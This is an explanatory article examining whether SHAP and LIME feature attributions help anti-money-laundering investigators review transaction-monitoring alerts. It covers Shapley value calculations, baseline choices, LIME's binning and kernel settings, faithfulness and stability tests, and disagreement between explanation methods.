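# Do SHAP and LIME explanations help investigators review money-laundering alerts?

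## How a money-laundering alert is raised and reviewed

Money laundering means hiding where criminal money came from, usually by moving it through accounts and businesses until it looks like ordinary income. Most countries require banks to watch their customers' transactions for signs of it and to report what they cannot explain. A large bank handles far more payments than its staff could read, so software screens them first. When a customer or a set of transactions meets the software's criteria, the software raises an alert, and a bank employee called an investigator reviews it. If the activity still looks suspicious after the review, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses such reports and passes the serious ones to law enforcement.

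Banks increasingly build this software with machine learning. A model gives each customer or alert a risk score, and banks commonly use a method such as SHAP or LIME to show the investigator which inputs raised the score. Whether that list helps depends on what the investigator has to do with it.

### From transactions to outcome

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and splitting deposits to stay under that threshold is a known laundering pattern, or typology, called structuring. For example, a customer might deposit $3,000 in cash ten times in a fortnight. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter in the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual for US bank examiners, describes a filter that would flag this customer because it looks for cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days.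 A bank whose only structuring filter looks for more than $10,000 in a single day would get no alert, and the manual uses such a bank as its example of a gap to close.

The next steps vary from bank to bank. FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, described a typical process in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). The bank maintains a monitoring system, reviews the alerts, gathers more information on the credible ones and turns them into cases. It then decides whether to report each case, documents the ones it drops and files suspicious activity reports (SARs) on the rest. FinCEN added that, in practice, cases often return to an earlier stage.

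Banks can use a model at several points in this process. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, Gerlings and Constantiou (2022) followed one European bank that ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules, then had a model score the less complex alerts from 1 to 100. The bank tried two uses for the score. In one, software automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%, and a dedicated team checked the closures. In the other, the score only set the order of work. Investigators saw a low, medium or high rating next to each alert and made the decision themselves. Some banks have a model score every customer directly, without applying rules first.

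Different people need an explanation under each of these designs. When the software closes alerts, investigators never see the closed ones, but auditors, the checking team and anyone who later reopens the file need to know why they were closed. Investigators who see the score on their screen have to decide how much weight to give it.

According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the investigator first decides whether the behaviour has a benign explanation, needs a deeper look or should be reported. The investigator reads the account history, checks what the bank knows about the customer and searches outside sources. The ten cash deposits may be a restaurant's takings. FFIEC points out that a house sale, an inheritance or a gift can also set off an alert because the money is out of character for the account. So the investigator's main task is to find out whether there is a reasonable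 explanation for the customer's activity. This is easy to confuse with an explanation of the score, which covers why the model scored the activity as it did.

The bank does not have to prove a crime to file a report. Findings typically go to a final decision maker, either one person or a committee. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment", and people still make it. In the Netherlands, no automated system decides whether to file, according to the Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. In Hong Kong, few banks use autonomous agents in their core detection systems, according to a study by the local regulator cited in Rowena's *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (2026).

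Much of the work is writing. FinCEN estimated that reviewing whether a case merits a first suspicious activity report takes 20 minutes on average, and that documenting why a case does not merit one takes 25 minutes. These are the regulator's planning assumptions, not measured times, but they suggest that an explanation that speeds up the decision but not the write-up would leave much of the work unchanged.

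### Rules, models and reasons

A rule is a condition set in advance. For example, the Dutch Banking Association describes a rule that raises an alert if a cash deposit exceeds €10,000. An investigator who receives that alert can immediately see why it was raised, and so can an auditor who opens the file two years later. This is a large part of why rules have lasted. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) describes them as the operational default because supervisors can easily audit and follow them. However, a rule shows only what triggered the alert, not whether the customer had a good reason for the cash.

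Each rule also typically tests a single kind of behaviour against a fixed threshold, so it flags many harmless customers and misses schemes that spread across several kinds of behaviour. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, describes two more weaknesses in *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024). Rules mostly cover a set period, such as a day or a month, and leave out what the customer did before it. They are also slow to update when a new laundering method appears, because staff have to translate it into measurable behaviour and then choose thresholds and customer segments. Retraining a model can be much faster. Many of the banks that had adopted AI told the HKMA they did so mainly because of the large number of false alerts.

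A model replaces the written condition with a calculation over many features, which are inputs such as the total cash deposited in the last three months. The calculation can pick up combinations of features. For example, a customer who makes structuring-like deposits and then sends money to high-risk countries may be more suspicious than two customers who each do one of these things. But the model's output is only a number. At the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, one of the planners who hand out alerts to investigators asked, "So, the low score. What does it mean?" Investigators left a written reason on the alerts they closed, but alerts closed by the software carried only the score, which is of little use to an auditor.

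Banks try to fill the gap with a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the model has produced its score and doesn't change the model. SHAP and LIME produce a kind called feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the score. The Dutch Banking Association's example lists three features under a customer's score of 0.97: total cash credited over three months (80%), round amounts in the last month (15%), and total cash debited in the last month (3%). This list looks a little like the reason attached to a rule-based alert, but it includes no threshold that the customer crossed, and the 80% doesn't show whether the cash was unusual for a business of that type.

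Banks can narrow the gap without an attribution. The same white paper describes banks training a separate small model for each laundering risk, so that an investigator can see which risk drove the alert. But separately trained models have trouble with risks that interact, and catching interactions was one of the attractions of machine learning.

### False positives and the missing ground truth

Papers on this subject tend to open with a false-positive rate whose source is hard to trace. The authors cited here did not measure the rate themselves. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) gives an average of 95% and credits it to "some statistics". Gerlings and Constantiou give 95 to 98% in their introduction and "over 90%" later, citing the same 2020 article both times. Nahimana and Gaba write that rates above 90 to 95% are frequently reported.

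The most traceable count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a report by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group of large American banks. Nineteen member banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing over 640,000 SARs in 2017, or roughly four SARs for every hundred alerts. That ratio seems to support the familiar 95% figure, but the two counts are not directly comparable. FinCEN noted that the alerts concerned only money laundering while the SARs included fraud, which makes the ratio too high. Several alerts can also lead to a single SAR, which makes it too low. The data are also nine years old, and FinCEN wrote in 2020 that it lacked detailed information on the alert stages.

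In a newer example, Rowena describes a global bank in Hong Kong whose false positives fell by 60% after it moved to an AI platform, but does not give the starting level, so the current rate is unknown. It seems safe to say that most alerts raised by rules end without a SAR, but no more precise figure is reliable for banks today.

In the same American survey, according to FinCEN, banks filed SARs on 42% of the alerts that had become cases. First reviewers therefore see alerts that are nearly all harmless, while case reviewers see alerts that lead to a SAR almost half the time. An explanation that helps at one stage may not help at the other, so a study is hard to use if it doesn't say which stage it tested.

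In these counts, a "false positive" is an alert that the bank did not report, even if the customer was in fact laundering money. Some of the customers it did report may have been innocent. Banks seldom learn whether a customer was laundering money. Gerlings and Constantiou note that the outcome of a SAR rarely gets back to the bank and that official investigations can take months. Among banks in the American survey that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, which does not in itself establish guilt.

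This matters because most models of this kind learn from labelled examples. The label might record that an investigator escalated the alert, that the bank filed a SAR, or that it eventually dropped the customer, all of which are actions by the bank. The Dutch Banking Association says "there is no gold standard", and that moving from escalations to SARs to dropped customers does not necessarily make the labels more accurate.

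Gerlings and Constantiou argue that a model should predict which behaviour a competent investigator would report, because the law asks banks to report suspicion and leaves the finding of guilt to others. This is a reasonable argument, but such a model also learns to overlook whatever past investigators habitually overlooked. Banks then feed investigators' decisions on new alerts back into training. If a persuasive explanation leads investigators to escalate alerts that they would otherwise have closed, those escalations count as evidence, at the next retraining, that the model was right.

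Researchers can know for certain which transactions are laundering if they use synthetic data. Nahimana and Gaba trained and tested their models on 9.5 million synthetic transactions, of which the simulation had marked about one in a thousand as laundering. They caution that results on such data don't show how well a model will perform in production. Researchers can also study card fraud instead, where the labels are much firmer because cardholders usually notice and dispute fraudulent charges. In a study of laundering alerts, "accuracy" will generally mean agreement with an earlier decision by the bank.

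### What would satisfy an investigator

People who ask whether an explanation satisfies investigators may mean any of four things. The first is whether investigators understand the attribution well enough to state correctly what drove the score. The second is whether investigators with the explanation make better decisions, or equally good ones faster, than investigators without it. The third is whether it helps investigators accept the model's recommendation when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The fourth is whether it supports a written justification that a colleague, an auditor or the financial intelligence unit can follow.

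An explanation can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest. Suppose the customer with the ten deposits does own a restaurant, and the screen attributes 80% of the score to cash. The investigator understands this, but it may not change the decision, because anyone reviewing the alert would have looked at the cash first. It gives little help in judging whether the model is wrong about this customer, since a launderer with the same deposits could get the same list. The percentage would also be of little use in a SAR. Nahimana and Gaba argue that an alert has to be defensible in terms of observable behaviour. Their example, which an investigator could put in a report almost unchanged, is an account whose transactions speed up sixfold within an hour before money goes out to seven new counterparties in thirty minutes.

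The third meaning should be kept separate from the second because average accuracy can hide over-reliance, which is accepting a model's recommendation when it is wrong. For example, if a model is right nine times in ten, an explanation that only makes people trust it more can raise their average accuracy while making them worse at catching the model's mistakes.

Evidence about explanations falls into three levels, which the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. At the lowest level, researchers compute a metric without involving people, for instance by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the score changes. These tests provide evidence of faithfulness (how accurately the explanation describes what the model computed), but not of usefulness (how much the explanation improves the reviewer's decision, speed or written reasoning).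 At the middle level, people, often students or online volunteers, do a simplified task, such as guessing the model's output from the explanation. At the highest level, the actual users do their job with their own tools and deadlines.

Secrecy is a major reason that studies at the highest level are scarce for money laundering. Banks can rarely share transaction data, and US law keeps even the existence of a SAR confidential. Gerlings and Constantiou observe that researchers have tended to study card fraud instead. An experiment in which professional fraud analysts review real card transactions belongs at the highest level for card fraud, but only comes close to it for money laundering. The reviewers are experts, but they judge a payment, often in minutes, while a money-laundering investigator judges months of a customer's behaviour and then has to write it up. Interviews fall outside the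 three levels. In the 23 interviews that Gerlings and Constantiou held at their bank, staff said what they wanted from an explanation, but only a test could show whether getting it would have improved their work.

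## How SHAP and LIME turn a score into a list of reasons

A risk model may add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, so nobody can read the reasons for a score of 0.90 directly from the model. SHAP and LIME change some of the customer's features, measure how the score changes, and turn the results into one number per feature. The two methods make different changes and combine the results differently, which is one reason their explanations for the same customer can differ.

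### The Shapley value

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the customer's score and the score at the baseline, the reference customer or group that SHAP compares the customer with.

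The difficulty is that models pick up combinations, so a feature's contribution depends on which other features are already in play. Shapley's answer was to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the rise that each feature produces:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), where w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here, i is the feature in question, φᵢ (phi) is its share of the score, and d is the number of features. S is any set of features that leaves out i, and the sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's average score when the features in S have the customer's real values and the others have baseline values. S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added, so the difference in brackets is how much adding i to S raises the average score.

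|S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features are put in random order.

The shares have several useful properties:

- **Efficiency:** they add up exactly to the gap between the customer's score and the baseline score.
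- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the score gets zero.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula with these three properties and a fourth, additivity. Additivity means that if a model's score is the sum of two smaller models' scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two models. The proof takes v as given, so it doesn't determine which baseline to use, and it is irrelevant to whether an investigator can use the shares. Vendors and researchers still often cite it as a reason to prefer SHAP.

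### A three-feature alert worked by hand

Suppose a model raises an alert on an invented customer who has deposited a lot of cash (C), sent transfers abroad (T) and opened a new account (N). The baseline is an ordinary customer who has done none of these things. The calculation needs the model's score for all eight combinations:

| Features set to this customer's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.05 |
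| C | 0.25 |
| T | 0.15 |
| N | 0.05 |
| C and T | 0.75 |
| C and N | 0.35 |
| T and N | 0.20 |
| C, T and N (the real customer) | 0.90 |

Cash can join four sets. It adds 0.20 to the empty set (0.25 − 0.05), 0.60 to T, 0.30 to N, and 0.70 to T and N together. Three features have six possible orders. Cash comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in two (once after T and once after N), so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The share for cash is therefore

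(1/3 × 0.20) + (1/6 × 0.60) + (1/6 × 0.30) + (1/3 × 0.70) = 0.450.

The same steps for the other two features give the full list:

| Feature | Rise when added first | Rise when added second | Rise when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits (C) | 0.20 | 0.60 after T, 0.30 after N | 0.70 | 0.450 |
| Transfers abroad (T) | 0.10 | 0.50 after C, 0.15 after N | 0.55 | 0.325 |
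| New account (N) | 0.00 | 0.10 after C, 0.05 after T | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The three values sum to 0.85, which is the gap between 0.90 and 0.05, as efficiency requires.

### What the list hides

Cash alone raises the score by 0.20, and transfers abroad alone raise it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.70, which is 0.40 more than the sum of their separate effects. That extra 0.40 is the largest single part of the score. An investigator would recognise the pattern of cash coming in and money then going abroad.

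SHAP divides this extra 0.40 equally between the two features. The total for cash consists of 0.20 for cash by itself, 0.20 for half of its combination with transfers, and 0.05 for half of a smaller combination with the new account. The screen shows only the totals, so the investigator sees "cash deposits +0.450" and "transfers abroad +0.325" as two separate reasons, each with many innocent explanations.

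A different model could produce the same list. For example, a model that starts at 0.05 and adds 0.450 for cash, 0.325 for transfers and 0.075 for a new account would have exactly the Shapley values in the table. But it would give a customer with only the cash deposits a score of 0.50, while the first model gives 0.25.

The difference matters if the investigator checks the transfers abroad and finds they were a data error. An investigator who subtracts 0.325 from 0.90 would expect a corrected score of about 0.58, which is still fairly high, but the first model would give 0.35.

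Researchers have developed versions of the Shapley value that credit combinations of features. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, would assign +0.40 to cash and transfers together, +0.20 to cash by itself, +0.10 to transfers by themselves, +0.10 to cash with a new account, and +0.05 to transfers with a new account. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) gives an efficient way to compute Shapley interactions among any number of features for models built from decision trees. A model with 54 features has 1,431 pairs, so a bank would have to show only the largest few. Even that short list would give no dates or amounts, and the investigator would still have to confirm from the account history that the cash came in before the transfers went out.

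### Avoiding every combination

Three features have eight combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of SHAP on several datasets, including real card payments with 54 features. A single payment with 54 features has about 18 quadrillion combinations, so SHAP software needs shortcuts.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It takes a sample of the combinations, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results: the baseline score plus one number for every feature present. The fit gives some combinations much more weight than others. For a combination with k of the d features present, the weight is

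(d − 1) / ( B × k × (d − k) ),

where B is the number of different ways to choose k features out of d. With ten features, a combination that has only one feature present weighs 70 times as much as a combination that has five. Combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full are the most informative about single features, since they show what happens when one feature joins an otherwise ordinary customer or leaves the real one. KernelSHAP also forces the numbers to add up to the gap between the two scores.

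Lundberg and Lee proved that this fit gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every combination. In practice it uses a small sample of them, so two runs on the same customer can give slightly different lists unless the bank fixes the random seed.

TreeSHAP is faster and needs no random sample of combinations, but it works only for models built from decision trees. Each tree puts a customer through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether cash deposits exceed €10,000, that ends at a leaf holding a number. The model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Only the few features tested on the way to a leaf can affect whether a customer lands there. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that uses this to track the proportion of all feature combinations that would end up in each leaf, without listing the combinations. The software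 can process one tree at a time because a feature's Shapley value for the whole model is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees.

The computing time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. One of the card-fraud models that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested had 50 trees with up to six leaves and a depth of three. For that model, the formula gives 2,700, up to a constant factor, instead of 18 quadrillion. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) says the method gains this speed by giving up generality. A bank that uses a neural network has to use KernelSHAP or another approximation.

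Card-fraud systems have to respond within milliseconds, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a separate neural network to predict the Shapley values in one step. The values displayed are therefore that network's estimates of how the fraud model works. Money-laundering investigators usually get an alert well after the transactions, so their banks have less need for such a network.

### What the customer is compared with

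Most models can't score a customer with the cash total left blank. SHAP has to put some other value in its place, and the baseline determines which. These are the main choices in use:

| Baseline | Value that replaces an absent feature |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Zero, or the average over all customers |
| Uniform | A random value from the feature's whole range |
| Marginal (interventional) | The values of a real customer picked at random |
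| Joint-marginal | Values from several real customers, picked separately for each feature |
| Conditional | The values of real customers who resemble this one on the features already present |
| Counterfactual | Values that would bring the score to a different outcome, such as "no alert" |

A zero baseline is simple, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can produce odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Zero is a sensible reference point for cash deposits, but an account age of zero means the account was opened today, which may itself be suspicious. With that baseline, SHAP would attribute almost none of a week-old account's score to its being new.

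With a marginal baseline, the bank supplies a background dataset of real customers. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the resulting SHAP values are the averages of those obtained by comparing the customer with each background customer in turn. The background dataset is therefore a comparison group, and choosing a different one can reorder the list of reasons.

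Suppose the invented customer runs a restaurant and the bank compares it with other restaurants that also deposit a lot of cash. Replacing its cash total with theirs doesn't change the score, so cash gets zero. The baseline score is now 0.25, transfers abroad get 0.525 and the new account gets 0.125. If half of the background customers are ordinary and half are cash-heavy restaurants, cash gets 0.225, transfers get 0.425 and the new account gets 0.100. The customer, the model and the score of 0.90 are the same in all three cases, but cash ranks first against ordinary customers, second against the mixed group and last against the restaurants.

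All of these lists are valid. The first explains why the customer scores higher than an ordinary customer, and the restaurant version explains why it scores higher than other restaurants. The comparison with restaurants would probably be more useful to an investigator, because it discounts the cash expected of a restaurant. A team checking whether the model relies too heavily on cash might prefer the comparison with an ordinary customer. Either way, the reader needs to know which comparison the bank made.

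Marginal baselines work poorly when features move together, as they often do in banking data. A model might use both the cash deposited in the last month and the cash deposited in the last three months. If SHAP combines this customer's €40,000 for the last month with another customer's €2,000 for the last three months, it creates an account that can't exist. The training data contained no such accounts, so the model's score for one is unreliable, but SHAP still includes it in the average.

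A conditional baseline avoids most impossible accounts by drawing only on customers who resemble this one, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In an example in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, an unused feature gets as much credit as a used one because the two are correlated. An investigator could therefore pursue a feature that had no influence on the score. Conditional values are also hard to estimate when few customers resemble the one under review. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found them highly sensitive to sparse data, and the unusual customers that monitoring systems look for tend to have few close matches.

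TreeSHAP users make a version of this choice through a software setting. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), the "interventional" option, then the default, computes its values from only a background dataset and the model's scores. The original "path-dependent" option uses the structure of the trees and approximates conditional values imperfectly. Under that option, two models that produce the same score for each customer can produce different lists of reasons. To reproduce a bank's SHAP values, a second analyst would need to know which option the bank used.

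The baseline can also affect how clear people find an explanation, and how confident they feel, even when the screen layout stays the same.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood and presents the simple model as the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out how the standard software does this for data in tables, which is the form most bank data takes:

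1. **Perturb the case.** The software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of customers in them. It then creates 5,000 artificial customers by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from that bin.
2. **Score the copies.** The bank's model scores each artificial customer.
3. **Weight them by closeness.** A copy gets less weight the more of its features fall in a different bin from the real customer's.
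4. **Fit a small linear model.** This model predicts the scores from a set of yes-or-no inputs, one per feature, for whether the copy is in the same bin as the real customer.
5. **Report the coefficients.** The screen lists the largest ones with their ranges, for example "cash deposits above €9,000: +0.48".

LIME gives different numbers from SHAP for the invented alert. Suppose each copy keeps or loses each of the three features with equal probability, and the scores are those in the first table. With the standard weighting, LIME's coefficients are 0.48 for cash, 0.35 for transfers and 0.08 for the new account. The order is the same as SHAP's, but the numbers sum to 0.91 instead of 0.85. The linear model also has a starting value of −0.12, so it gives the real customer a score of 0.79, while the bank's model gives 0.90. The scores differ because a linear model can't reproduce the jump that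 occurs when cash and transfers appear together. KernelSHAP prevents this mismatch in the total by using Lundberg and Lee's weights and requiring the numbers to add up, but its numbers don't show the effect of the combination either.

The kernel width, one of several settings that change LIME's results, controls how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar to the original. Narrowing it from the standard 1.5 to 0.5 in the invented alert raises the coefficient for cash from 0.48 to 0.64. In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg on wine data, changing the width turned a coefficient from negative to positive, so the feature would have switched from counting against the prediction to supporting it.

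The standard width also makes LIME less local than its name suggests. The width grows with the number of features, and by the formula Garreau and von Luxburg give, a copy that differs from the customer on every feature still gets 51% of the weight of a perfect match.

LIME's explanations also depend on the bins. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a simple linear model on a case in the middle of its range, and moving from four bins to five pushed all of LIME's coefficients close to zero, although the model used every feature. They also showed that any two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise. This is a serious limitation for money laundering. If a quarter of customers deposit more than €9,000 in cash, LIME would put a customer with €12,000 in the same bin as one with €400,000 and treat their deposits identically.

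The number of copies and the random seed affect the explanation too, since each run draws new copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concluded that LIME explanations involve several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more copies reduces the random variation, but LIME still draws each feature independently, which creates the same kind of impossible account as a marginal baseline in SHAP. The user also decides how many features the explanation may include.

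LIME has some guarantees. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's, and features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well LIME's small model fits and showing this to the user. For the invented alert, a note that the explanation reproduces a score of 0.79 instead of 0.90 would at least show the investigator that something is missing from the list.

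### How to read "+0.45"

In the invented alert, "cash deposits +0.45" means that this customer's cash deposits contributed 0.45 to the difference between the customer's score and the baseline score. SHAP calculates this by replacing the baseline's cash deposits with the customer's and averaging the change in the model's score over every order in which the features can be added.

A Shapley value of 0.45 means that the feature added 0.45 to the score, not that there is a 45% chance the customer is laundering money. At best, the full score of 0.90 estimates how likely the bank would be to escalate or report such a customer, which is different from the probability of guilt. Shapley values can't be probabilities at all, because they are negative when a feature lowers the score.

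Setting cash back to the baseline lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, a fall of 0.70 rather than the 0.45 attributed to cash. If the customer really stopped depositing cash, there might be no money to send abroad, so the transfers would change too. Sarpong and Commey found claims in applied papers that a feature "caused" a prediction, or that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution. They point out that no standard attribution method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions.

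The scale can also mislead. Many tree-based models add up log-odds and convert the total to a probability at the end. SAS's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anti-Money Laundering*, a white paper from a software vendor, gives the conversion for logistic regression, which works similarly. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If the software explains log-odds, the share for cash in the invented alert becomes +2.67. If the bank displays percentages of the total, as in the Dutch Banking Association's example, it becomes 53%. Both figures describe the same alert as the original share, but a percentage doesn't show how large the gap was.

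Reviewers often see less than the full list. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a screen that showed only the four features with the largest attributions, positive or negative, so for a payment with 54 features the visible bars may not add up to the score. Below the chart, the software turned the values into short sentences called reason codes, such as "Age value of 70 is high". For the invented customer, a similar template would produce "Cash deposits value of €40,000 is high". The software only fills in a feature's name and value, though the result reads like a reason an investigator might write. The word "high" also doesn't show which customers the bank compared this one with.

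## Whether the explanation matches the model and the customer

An investigator who reads "cash deposits +0.45" could ask whether the deposits really raised the model's score by that much, whether the model was right to treat them as suspicious, and whether the account history contains deposits the investigator can look up. Each question needs its own evidence, because an explanation can correctly describe how the model reached its score even if the model is wrong about the customer.

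### A faithful explanation of a wrong reason

Suppose a bank's investigators spent a year escalating almost every alert from one branch after a scandal there. The bank trains its model on escalations, so the model learns that the branch predicts escalation. Its score starts at 0.05, and it adds 0.20 for large cash deposits and 0.50 for an account at that branch. A restaurant owner who banks there and deposits a lot of cash gets a score of 0.75, and SHAP attributes 0.20 to the cash and 0.50 to the branch. Both numbers describe the model exactly. But an identical restaurant with an account at another branch would score 0.25, and nothing in the owner's transactions accounts for the extra 0.50.

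This error is easy to spot because the screen shows the branch. If the branch had opened recently, the model might have learned the same pattern from the age of the accounts, and the screen would show "new account +0.50". Many investigators would probably accept that as a reason.

An unfaithful explanation can also help by luck. If LIME listed only the cash, it would misdescribe this model but could still lead the investigator to deposits that matter. Researchers therefore have to test the explanation against the model, because experts can't judge faithfulness by whether the reasons sound sensible.

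### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes features in the order that the explanation ranks them and scores the customer again after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall early. An insertion test starts from the baseline and puts the features back in the same order, so the score should rise early. For the invented alert from the previous section, with its score of 0.90, the deletion test gives:

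| Order of removal | Score after one | Score after two | Score after three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, transfers abroad, new account (SHAP's order) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New account, transfers abroad, cash (reversed) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A lower average is better in the deletion test, but a higher one is better in the insertion test. In the insertion test, SHAP's order averages 0.63, compared with 0.38 for the reverse order. Researchers usually call these averages deletion AUC and insertion AUC, for "area under the curve".

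Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a version that tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its score:

1 − (1/d) × Σ ( H(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾) ) / ( H(x⁽ᵈ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾) )

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the case with its top k features removed, d is the number of features, and the sum runs from k = 1 to d. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at a score of 0.5. The fraction is the share of the total rise in uncertainty reached by step k. If the ranking is faithful, most of the rise happens early and the result is close to zero.

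The formula works best if the model is uncertain once every feature has been removed. In the invented alert, the model is more certain at the baseline score of 0.05 than at 0.90. Uncertainty therefore rises and then falls as features are removed, so the result would mean little. Baseline scores are likely to be low whenever what the model detects is rare, as laundering is.

The version of SHAP that scores best can also differ between the two tests. Across five datasets, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues got the best deletion result with a baseline of zero (0.11, against 0.15 to 0.20 for other versions), although the gaps were about as large as the spread in the results. They got the best insertion result, 0.95, with a version that compares each case with background cases whose scores fall in a chosen range.

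Both tests check only the order of the features, so a list that gave cash 0.80, transfers 0.04 and the new account 0.01 would score the same as SHAP's. The tests also have to replace each removed feature with another value, which creates the same impossible accounts as a marginal baseline.

Pousette and Rosendal (2024), in *Explainable Anti-Money Laundering*, ran a deletion test on simulated bank accounts with 31 features. They used a graph neural network, which scores an account using its own data and that of the accounts it exchanges money with. For both LIME and SHAP, about 15 features accounted for most of the change in the model's output. A screen that lists only the top six would leave out more than half of these features.

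### Small changes and repeated runs

Stability is a separate property. If a customer's cash total changes from €40,000 to €40,500 and the score barely moves, the list of reasons should barely move either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured this as

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ ),

where ε is the small change in the data, φ is the list of shares and f is the score. The top line is the distance between the old and new lists, and the bottom line is the change in the score, plus a small constant δ that prevents division by zero. Lower is more stable. Suppose the score stays the same and δ is 0.01. If the shares in the invented alert move from 0.450, 0.325 and 0.075 to 0.440, 0.330 and 0.080, the result is about 1.2. If cash and transfers swap places, it is about 17.7.

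A low instability value doesn't always mean that an explanation is good. Standard LIME could look very stable only because it treats all customers in the same bins alike. If the model's score jumps at a threshold of €10,000, a faithful explanation has to change there too. These measures are useful for finding faults in an explanation, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the measures did not predict any benefit to the people reading it.

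LIME's explanation for the same customer also varies from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Grouping ages into bands seemed to change LIME's explanations less than SHAP's, but LIME's noise may have hidden the effect. A bank can fix the random seed, which makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate.

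### When explainers disagree

The clearest figures on disagreement between explanation methods come from a fraud model in use at an online retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) applied LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter to the same payments, each of which had 111 features. TreeInterpreter, which works on tree models, follows a case down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the average score at the splits that test it. Each explanation listed six features.

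| Pair | Top-six features in common | Average number out of six |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% | 3.2 |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% | 2.5 |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% | 1.4 |

Two random lists would share about 5%, so the methods were clearly detecting some common signal. But the reasons a reviewer saw depended heavily on which method the company had installed.

LIME's lists also varied much less from payment to payment. Across all the payments, LIME used only 34 of the 111 features, while SHAP used 89 and TreeInterpreter 107. LIME's most common feature appeared in 89.7% of its explanations, compared with 45.3% for TreeInterpreter's. A feature that appears in about 90% of explanations does little to help investigators tell payments apart, though LIME may still be right, since a model may rely on one feature nearly every time.

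Pousette and Rosendal found a similar pattern on simulated laundering data when they compared LIME, SHAP and GraphSVX, a Shapley-based method for graph models. Any two methods shared roughly 40 to 60% of their top five to ten features, but ranked only 10 to 20% in the same position.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 21 had run into disagreements between explanations of the same prediction. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. Data scientists tend to compare several methods, but an investigator who sees only one list of reasons cannot tell whether another method would have given different ones.

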